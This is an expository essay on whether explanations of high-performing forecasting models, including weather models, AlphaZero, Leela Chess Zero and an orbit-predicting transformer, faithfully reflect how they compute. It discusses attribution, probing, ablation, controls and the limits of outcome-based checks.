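# Checking whether a superhuman forecaster's explanation matches how it forecasts

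## Forecasts, explanations and three separate checks

A machine-learned forecaster is a computer model that derives its prediction rules from past records, whereas an older kind of model uses equations that scientists wrote. In several fields, including weather, machine-learned models now forecast as well as, and sometimes better than, human experts or the physical models that experts spent decades building. Because of that success, researchers also want to learn from the models. If a model predicts floods better than the theory of floods does, it may contain something the theory lacks, and explaining the model might reveal it. But good forecasts do not show that the explanation is right, either about the model or about floods.

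The 2022 floods in Pakistan are a mild example. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that FuXi-S2S, a machine-learned model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, predicted the extreme rain earlier than the comparable model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Maps made from FuXi-S2S highlighted precursor patterns in the tropical central Pacific and western Indian Ocean, which the review calls consistent with the known physical drivers of the event and "reassuring from a mechanism perspective".

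Those maps pointed to causes that scientists already knew. A map that pointed to an unknown cause would be more tempting, and many researchers hope for one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) says that looking inside AI weather models "might lead to new scientific discoveries". In the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *How AI Is Changing Climate Science*, the climate scientist Antonios Mamalakis expects AI to become "a scientific tool, not just a forecasting tool".

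The word "driver" hides a step here. A warm patch of ocean can drive the forecast, meaning that the model would have given a different number without it. It can also drive the rain. The maps concern drivers of the forecast, and a discovery would concern drivers of the rain. Three checks lie between the two:

- **Reliability** is how well the forecasts match the outcomes.
- **Faithfulness** is how well the explanation matches what the model computes.
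- **Correspondence to the world** is whether the model's way of reaching the forecast matches how the event comes about.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, draw much the same distinction between the three checks and argue that passing the first two does not establish the third. For Pakistan, there is some evidence on the third, from outside FuXi-S2S. *Windows of opportunity for predicting seasonal climate extremes* reports perturbation experiments, in which researchers alter some conditions in a simulation. The researchers found that a strong La Niña, a cooling of the tropical Pacific, promoted the combination of high pressure over the western North Pacific and a displaced jet stream that led to the rain. This supports the Pacific part of the map.

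Reliability and correspondence can even conflict. AI weather models rival physical ones in accuracy, but *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that they fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow until they change the weather everywhere. The paper attributes both the accuracy and this failure to coarse training data, which leave out fast, small-scale motion. Models trained on less coarse data followed physics more closely but forecast less accurately.

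People use "faithfulness" to mean two things. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model from one whose steps match the model's internal steps. The second is more demanding, and it is the one that matters to someone who wants to learn a mechanism.

### Who states the drivers

A *stated driver* is a driver that an explanation names. The explanation can come from the model itself or from another source. For example, a language model that gives a 70% chance of a recession can also write a paragraph of reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes in its survey of failures that such explanations are often unfaithful, since many plausible stories fit the same behaviour after the fact.

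Most scientific forecasters produce only numbers, so the explanation must come from elsewhere. Often an attribution tool computes a score for each input. Sometimes an analyst finds a *feature*, a direction in the model's internal state that can be treated as one unit, looks at when it is active, and gives it a label such as "tropical cyclone". The label is the analyst's hypothesis. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) warns that changing a labelled feature may improve a forecast even if the feature does not act as the physical process in its label. Sometimes the model's developers provide the explanation in a case study with maps, using a case they chose themselves.

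### Two forecasters with the same record

A made-up example shows what the various tools measure. Suppose two forecasters predict a season's rainfall from sea temperature x1 and wind x2, all measured as departures from normal. Forecaster A computes 2·x1, and forecaster B computes x1 + x2. In every season on record x1 and x2 have been equal, so the two forecasters' past forecasts are identical and they score the same on every measure of reliability.

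*Sensitivity* is how much a forecast changes when one input changes slightly. For a smooth model f, it is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) equates this derivative with a diagnostic that weather forecasters have long computed from physical models. A's sensitivity is 2 to sea temperature and 0 to wind, while B's is 1 to each.

*Attribution* divides a forecast among its inputs, relative to some baseline. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formula for a linear model, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the input's coefficient times its distance from the mean. In a season when both inputs are 3 and the mean is 0, both forecasters predict 6. A's attributions are (6, 0) and B's are (3, 3). If the baseline moves to 3, every attribution drops to zero, but the sensitivities don't change.

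What an attribution explains depends partly on the baseline, so two baselines can give different attributions without either being wrong. Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment with a network that computes global mean temperature from a yearly map. With a baseline of zero, the attribution explained why the network gave 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and the credit was spread broadly across the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, it showed which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and land and the mid-latitude oceans stood out.

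Correlated inputs make attributions harder to interpret. Many attribution tools use Shapley values, an idea from game theory. They reveal the inputs one at a time, credit each with the change it makes to the expected forecast, and average over all the orders. The tool needs a rule for inputs it has not yet revealed. It can hold them at the baseline, which gives the attributions above, or infer them from the inputs already revealed. In this record, x1 can be inferred exactly from x2, the wind. Under the second rule, revealing the wind first moves A's expected forecast from 0 to 6, even though A never reads the wind. Averaging the two orders gives (3, 3) for A, and the same for B.

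| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2·x1 | x1 + x2 |
| Forecast when x1 = x2 = 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitivities | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Attributions, unrevealed input held at 0 | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Attributions, unrevealed input inferred | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Forecast when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | 2 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues found this on real health records. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and the inferring method still gave body mass index some importance. They call the hold-at-baseline method "true to the model" and the inferring method "true to the data", and they see a use for the latter. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the inferring method identified more of those 40 than the hold-at-baseline method did, because it spread credit over all the informative genes. The inferring method is therefore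 a reasonable way to choose what to test, but it does not correctly describe what forecaster A computes.

Other models with identical predictions also differ in their explanations, as A and B do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that gave identical predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In about 35% of them, the two models' rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The predictions were yes-or-no classifications, so "identical" is a looser match there than between A and B. Models of the same type mostly agreed on the rankings, but tree-based and linear models often disagreed. Changing the explanation method can alter an explanation as much as changing the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation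 between explanations of the same prediction was also below 0.5.

### Interventions, ablations and controls

An *intervention* is a change made to a model's input or internal state to see how the forecast responds. For example, when both forecasters are given x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, a season that has never occurred, A returns 2 and B returns 1. This test takes a minute and establishes what each model computes.

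Real interventions need something to compare against. Oh and Jin describe a good one from medicine. DeGrave and colleagues had trained networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, and maps of the networks' reliance lit up the markers that show which side of the body is which. To test this, the researchers swapped the marker between a positive and a negative image. The output moved far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The random patch is a *control*, a comparison that shows what a test yields when the explanation is false. Without it, a sceptic could say that any tampering with an X-ray upsets the network. (The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where the markers no longer went with the diagnosis.)

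An *ablation* is an intervention that removes one internal component. Researchers set the component to zero or to its average over the training data, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes. Setting it to zero can push the model into a state that never occurs naturally. A large effect alone proves little. As a control, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies a vision model, proposes disturbing the same place by the same amount in some other way to see how much of the effect remains. Removing a component that matters may also change nothing, because networks often have redundant pathways and another may take over.

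A sensible-looking explanation still needs controls, because an analysis can seem to find something that isn't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity with the standard analysis of the day. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for AI. In the paper's own demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier reading the model's internal states could tell positive sentences from negative ones with better than trivial accuracy, although the model had learned nothing about sentiment. An analyst who finds "sentiment" in a trained network should therefore check how much of it an untrained one would show.

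Faithfulness tests usually change the inputs that an explanation ranks high and check whether the forecast moves more than when the low-ranked inputs change. These interventions have a weakness in the physical sciences. Higgs and colleagues point out that wind, pressure and temperature constrain each other, so changing one alone can produce a physically impossible atmosphere. The test still shows how the model responds to that input, but it may not show how the model handles real weather.

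### What only the next season can settle

None of this shows whether the rain follows A's formula or B's. Testing that requires a season with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, when 2 units of rain would show that B is wrong and 1 unit would show that A is wrong. Real rainfall is noisy, so one such season would not be enough, but another fifty seasons with x1 = x2 would add nothing. In Oh and Jin's medical version of the problem, sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones, so a model could detect posture instead of disease. Only a sick patient lying like a healthy one would reveal this.

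Agreement among models does not replace that season. According to the University of Virginia School of Data Science, Mamalakis regards it as a good sign of physics when different models agree on where they agree and disagree. Such agreement is some evidence, and in his study of US winter rain, decades of research on El Niño support it. But models trained on the same record can also rely on the same stand-in, and Thackshanaramana's result suggests that agreement partly depends on which types of model are compared.

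The outcome needed to check a forecast may also come late or provide little evidence. Projections of global temperature under different pollution scenarios, for example, concern the distant future. Other outcomes are rare. Seasonal forecasters typically test their systems on 20 to 30 past years, which *Windows of opportunity for predicting seasonal climate extremes* describes as very few for judging skill on extremes, especially when several drivers of the event have to act together. Rainfall extreme enough to occur one year in ten would appear about two or three times in such a record. In economics and public health, the first published figure is often provisional, so a forecast that looked right in May can look wrong in August after late reports come in.

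Outcomes are hardest to use when people change them because of the forecast. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves (cited in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025). Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simple epidemic example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Officials impose distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2, and distancing always works. There are then few cases if the forecast is above 1/2 and many otherwise, so no forecast probability is correct.

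Their remedy is to forecast what would happen under each policy, with many cases if there is no distancing and few if there is. Both forecasts can be true, and neither depends on what the forecaster announces. But officials will choose only one policy. If they impose distancing and cases stay low, nobody observes what would have happened without it. That observation would have been the most direct test of an explanation that named social contact as the cause of the expected wave.

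Even a prompt and final outcome tests the forecast, not the explanation. The Brier score, a standard mark for probability forecasts, is −(f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so it takes no account of the reasons for the forecast. Suppose 2 units of rain fall in the season with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, as A forecast. If A's developers had said that A weighs sea temperature and wind equally, their explanation would still be wrong despite the perfect forecast. B's forecast was bad, but its developers explained it faithfully when they said that B adds the two. To test a stated driver against outcomes, someone must first turn it into a claim about the world that implies its own forecast. For example, "Rain depends on sea temperature and not on wind" implies 2 units for that season, so a fall of 1 would have refuted it.

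## Chess: concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

A computer can play a chess position to the end in seconds, then return to the same position and try a different move. If an explanation is still hard to check under those conditions, the wait for outcomes can't be the only reason a forecaster's explanations are hard to check.

Much of the work on explaining superhuman chess concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. One is a neural network, (p, v) = f_θ(z₀), which takes a position z₀ and returns p, a probability for each possible next move, and v, a forecast of the game's result. The other is a tree search, which plays out possible continuations, runs the network on the positions that arise,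 and spends most of its computation on the lines that look best. AlphaZero then plays the move selected by the search. Training moves v towards the final results of games and p towards the search's output, so p is also a forecast of what the program will choose after more calculation.

A commentator who writes that AlphaZero moved its queen "to regroup its pieces" is claiming that regrouping helped cause the move. To check that claim, someone has to find regrouping, or a similar concept, in AlphaZero's computation.

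### Human concepts in the network

McGrath and colleagues began with concepts that players already have. Some, such as king safety, came from the hand-written formulas of Stockfish, another chess engine, and the researchers wrote 116 more. For each concept they fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, with the weights chosen to approximate the concept's value. They fitted probes at every layer and at many stages of training, and scored them on positions not used for fitting.

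A probe can succeed even when the network hasn't learned the concept, as the sentiment classifier on a random language model did. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board, on the untrained network and on random labels. Scores on these controls were typically low. In the trained network, the probes could read many concepts after about 32,000 of a million training steps. AlphaZero had therefore learned to represent these concepts, at least in part, without being taught them.

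McGrath and colleagues say that their kind of probe shows correlation and not causation, so it can't establish whether AlphaZero uses the concepts it finds. For example, the probe could read a Stockfish concept called imbalance in early layers but could no longer read it by the last shared layer, and the concept had almost no weight when they modelled AlphaZero's forecast v as a function of such concepts.

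The probes also revealed little about the second half of the network. Most scores stopped rising by about layer 10 of 20, and most of the patterns that an automatic method found in later layers remained unexplained. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move, did so with only 50–65% accuracy.

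### Extracting a concept without a human label

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts in those late layers. They had some reason to expect them there, because the layer 19 activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. On the raw board, the difference was negligible (728 against 730).

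To find advanced material, they picked positions from AlphaZero's games where the current network and a slightly weaker version preferred different moves. The two versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61%. In each position they ran the search and took two lines of play from it, the one AlphaZero chose and one it rated clearly worse. They then recorded the network's activations at each step t, z_t⁺ along the chosen line and z_t⁻ along the worse one, and solved for a vector v:

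minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T

The product v·z is the concept's score in a position, so the constraint requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse line at every step. The researchers minimise ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, to push most entries to zero, because a concept should be a small unit. The formula as written has a useless solution, the all-zero vector, so a working version needs a positive margin in the constraint. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also added worse lines that branch off later, after one move, two moves and so on, to narrow down the possible vectors.

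Such a vector is easy to find. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, while a line of 20 moves with 15 branch points gives only about 300 comparisons, so some vector will almost always separate the chosen line from the others, whether or not the network uses that vector as a unit. Schut and colleagues accept that many candidates are familiar concepts or fit only one position, and they use two filters to remove those candidates.

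The first filter is *teachability*. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector again scores the chosen line above a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one whose preferred move matched the final network's in under 20% of cases. They trained the student to imitate the final network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

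The second filter is *novelty*. The researchers summarised the activations from human games by a set of directions uᵢʰ, did the same for AlphaZero's games with uᵢᵃ, and measured how well k directions from each set could rebuild v:

novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games rebuild the vector better. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both.

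The test of teachability included a proper control, in which students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. These students learned much less than students trained on prototypes. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random test positions, so part of the benefit was general, and the prototypes may simply be good training examples.

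Novelty depends on what "human" means in the formula. The human directions come from AlphaZero's network as it processes positions from grandmasters' games, so they summarise what arises in those games, as the network represents it. The formula could therefore count an idea as novel because it rarely arises in play, even though a grandmaster may well understand it.

Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero uses the vector when it chooses a move. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), does test this, with a method called amplification. The researchers strengthen a concept's vector in the network's internal state and measure how well the network then solves puzzles about that concept. If it solves more of them, that is evidence that the vector affects its play. They ran this test on concepts from a collection of puzzles that people had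 sorted by theme, not on the new concepts. They also describe no comparison with a random vector, so it is hard to tell how much any change of that size would have affected the results. The main text of the journal version omits the test.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's review of the preprint, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, a former world champion, had co-written the paper by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the four already knew AlphaZero's play well.

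Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first had two hours at home to solve four puzzles per concept. They then spent an hour on the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play beside them, and finally had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or description of any concept. Schut and colleagues report 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which appears to count the repeated ones, so each player probably saw 24 to 32 different positions.

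| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

(The journal prints the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16, as does the preprint's 44%.)

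All four grandmasters improved, one of them by a single puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version reports a standard error of 0.12 and describes the gain as statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because puzzles come in whole numbers and any way of spreading a net gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts with that pattern of rises and falls gives at least about 0.3. Even at 0.3, the gain is more than twice its standard error. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence. If the two were equally likely, ten concepts that changed would split eight to two or more unevenly about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

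A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student networks were compared with networks taught on random positions, but the paper describes no players who practised on AlphaZero's games without the selected concepts. Such players might have improved as well. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player could conclude that the best moves in these puzzles tend to be slow and strange-looking, and start looking for them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call priming, and reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but a comparison would have been better evidence. Since the players studied different concepts, the researchers could have tested each player on a concept that only another player had studied.

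Players were graded against AlphaZero's move, and according to the preprint they got no credit for finding it for the wrong reason. The scores therefore measure agreement with one trained network, and McGrath and colleagues had found that such networks can disagree. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black has two main third moves that many players today consider equally good. Two training runs of AlphaZero gave one of these moves about 90% of the probability, while two other runs gave the other move more than 85%. A player graded against the first two runs would be marked wrong for choosing the move that the other two rated more probable. Puzzles with one clearly best move avoid this problem, but grading by the engine's choice can't show how many of the study's puzzles are like that.

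### Whether the concept drove the move

If a larger study with a control group confirmed that grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying a concept, would that show that the concept had caused AlphaZero to choose those moves?

It wouldn't, for the same reason that nobody could tell forecasters A and B apart from fifty seasons of equal sea temperature and wind. Someone who had watched A through all those seasons could predict A's forecasts perfectly with B's formula. The grandmasters saw only positions that the vector had selected, with AlphaZero's continuations, and not the vector itself, so they could have learned anything those positions had in common.

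The researchers are unsure what one of the concepts is. They describe AlphaZero as using tactical threats for long-term and preventive ends, and often improving the placement of its pieces, but they warn that this description may not capture the whole concept. They also linked the concept's vector to known concepts in a graph, where it was connected to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. One grandmaster, whose score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, described an idea in it as "not natural".

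In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a normal developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The detour's only immediate effect is to move a black pawn one square, but this weakens Black's king enough that, several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

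Schut and colleagues take the grandmaster's failure to find such plans as a hint of knowledge that people lack. The blogger's simpler explanation is that humans often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. On this view, AlphaZero's advantage here was calculation. The objection is serious because AlphaZero's search calculates a great deal. It also offers another explanation for the grandmasters' progress, since a player who has just read AlphaZero's long lines may calculate further along similar ones.

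Researchers could test more directly whether a concept drives AlphaZero's moves by subtracting the concept's vector from the network's state in new positions, running the search again, and counting how often AlphaZero changes its move. As a control, they could subtract random vectors of the same length. Schut and colleagues report no such experiment on the concepts they discovered. Their results give fair evidence that very strong players learned something from AlphaZero's lines, weaker evidence that they learned the selected concepts, and almost no evidence about whether those concepts drove AlphaZero's moves.

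### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran interventions of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they switched the search off and studied whether the network that proposes moves looks ahead to future moves in a single pass or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

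The researchers wanted puzzles where looking ahead should matter, so from 900,000 they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. Their main tool was *activation patching*. They made a corrupted copy of each puzzle, for example by adding or removing a piece, that changed Leela's preferred move but barely changed the weaker version's output. Leela keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on the original puzzle and replaced one square's state, at one layer, with the state from the corrupted copy. If Leela's confidence in the right move fell, the replaced state had held information it needed.

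The squares of future moves had a large effect on the choice of first move. If each side's turn counts as one move, the third move is the player's own next turn. Patching the square where that move would land, at layer 10, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. As a control, patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

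They also found that a single number in one component controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When they set this number to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also read the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

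This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing one part of the internal state affected the output more than changing other parts did. It covers only selected puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work, finding that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly with the position.

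The claim that Leela looks ahead is well tested, but using that mechanism to explain its moves can go wrong, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They passed the activations of each intermediate layer straight to the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it with a wrong one. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

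Leela still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square mattered, and in 61.6% of cases the single number mattered more than the other 4,095 combined. Leela had computed the winning line but played a different move, usually a quiet one where the solution was a sacrifice.

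The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they pushed its internal state in a direction that reduces the weight on the opponent's threats, as Stockfish measures them. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than random directions produced, although it failed 129 puzzles it had solved before. "Safety" is still partly the analysts' label. Stockfish's formulas are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, steering with some other concepts also beat the random directions, and the paper does not describe how the network implements the preference.

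Showing that a mechanism exists and has causal effects is therefore not enough to explain a single move. Leela looked ahead in both groups of puzzles, but this accounts for its move in only one of them. Similarly, even if subtracting a concept's vector changed some of AlphaZero's network's preferences, later layers or the search could still override the concept in a particular position. When Sandmann and colleagues turned Leela's search back on and gave it enough time, the engine found the forgotten moves, so an account of the network alone would have been wrong about what the whole program plays.

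### Exact rules and instant replays

These experiments rely on some unusual advantages of chess. Removing a pawn normally leaves another possible position, so researchers can alter the input without creating the kind of impossible state that Higgs and colleagues warn about in weather. The rules also let researchers check a program's consistency without knowing the outcome of a game. For instance, swapping the colours and turning the board round should not change the program's evaluation, even in positions no human can judge.

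Researchers can also test a claim about chess separately from any claim about the network. "The queen sacrifice works because Black's pawn is on h6" describes the position, not AlphaZero's activations. To test it, they can put the pawn back on h7 and play on. If the claim is right, White's advantage should disappear. An engine's evaluation is also a forecast, but a different engine can check it, and published tables give the exact result for endings with seven pieces or fewer. A grandmaster can therefore learn from the sacrifice, and justifiably trust it, without knowing whether the extracted concept played any part in AlphaZero's choice.

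Few other forecasters work under these conditions. In weather forecasting, for example, the equations of the atmosphere are known only approximately at the scales a model can handle, and the 2022 monsoon can be rerun without La Niña only inside another model.

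## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts without Newton's law

When a model predicts a planet's orbit around a star, researchers can test the claim that it has learned gravity by comparing what it learned with Newton's law of gravitation. They have no such standard for checking an explanation of AlphaZero, because no known formula gives the best move in a chess position. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant.

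In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted planets' positions very well, but it didn't explain why the orbits were ellipses or apply to other problems, whereas Newton's law did both. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that forecasts orbits had learned Newton's law or only something like Kepler's ellipses.

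They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, ignoring the planets' pull on each other. For each system they listed the coordinates of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months, which gave a total of 20 billion tokens (items of data). They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so that forecasting an orbit meant predicting the next item in a sequence, as language models do with words. They used a 109-million-parameter transformer, the design behind most language models.

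Its forecasts for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### Testing how the model extrapolates

Vafa and colleagues didn't look inside the network. They studied its *inductive bias*, which is a learner's tendency to choose some functions over others when the data fit many. A physicist who saw a few measured forces would assume that the rest also depended on mass and distance. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in a similar way, and their *inductive bias probe* tests whether it does:

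1. The researchers choose a *state*, the set of quantities that matter according to the theory. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. They *fine-tune* a fresh copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. They compare the copies' predictions on new inputs. Two inputs in the same state should get the same answer from any given copy, whereas inputs in different states should often get different answers.

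The paper's simplest example is a walker on a line of five squares who steps left, steps right or stays put. The state is the walker's current square, and each invented dataset labels the squares 0 or 1 at random. A transformer trained on such walks always predicted a legal next step, so it seemed to keep track of the square. But after fine-tuning on the labels, it scored only 0.48 for giving the same answer to walks that end on the same square, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). An untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same labels scored 0.27. The best of the five network types, an older design called an LSTM, scored 0.78.

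For orbits, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples, in which each answer was a weighted sum of the state. They compared the fine-tuned copies with an *oracle*, a simple model that received the true state as input, and found a poor match. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

This comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because the oracle received the planet's mass and an orbit contains almost no information about it. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but a heavier planet also needs a stronger pull to change its course, and the two effects cancel. Vafa and colleagues largely removed this problem in a second version, but the transformer still did badly. They trained it on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and fine-tuned it on two points from each orbit before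 testing it on the rest, so that it could infer quantities that stay constant.

### Reading a formula out of the forces

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. They used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The transformer predicted the force poorly at the other points. A simple method that looked up the two known examples with the most similar true states did well on the same task.

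Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find a formula that described its predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, which searches combinations of variables and operations for a formula that is both short and accurate. The program they used, PySR, scores each candidate by how much accuracy it gains for the complexity it adds, as Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. The search could use addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines, so it could have found Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran it on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies.

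| Source of the force predictions | Formula recovered (F is proportional to) |
|---|---|
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁·m₂/r² (Newton's law) |
| Transformer, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

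None of the transformer's formulas is a plausible law of gravity. Three of them don't contain the distance, and their values vary by less than a factor of two, while the planets' masses alone vary by a factor of 10,000. The version with more similar masses gave m₁/e^r, which is also wrong, although it grows with one mass and shrinks with distance.

The evidence doesn't fully support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Each sample, or "galaxy", was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, so the model had no systematic difference between samples to respond to. More likely, no short formula fitted the predictions, and the search returned a different bad fit each time.

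Symbolic regression can return nonsense even when the data follow a simple law. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) applied it directly to a simulation of six bodies under an inverse-square force, and one of the resulting formulas contained the term 0.426/(367·y₄ − 1470). A strange formula alone is therefore weak evidence about a model. The planetary-orbit result is informative because the same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

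### Absent, or out of reach?

The argument from these tests is that a model that had learned Newton's law would need only a little fine-tuning to predict forces, so this model's failure to predict them shows that it hadn't learned the law. The first premise is the weak point, because fine-tuning might fail to connect the new task to something the network already computes.

A small test in the same paper shows how this could happen. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five planets, with the true strength of the force at 10 of 450 points. The prompt didn't say that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other points were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from them. The models had trained on large amounts of text about physics, so their failure to apply the law here doesn't show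 that they hadn't learned it.

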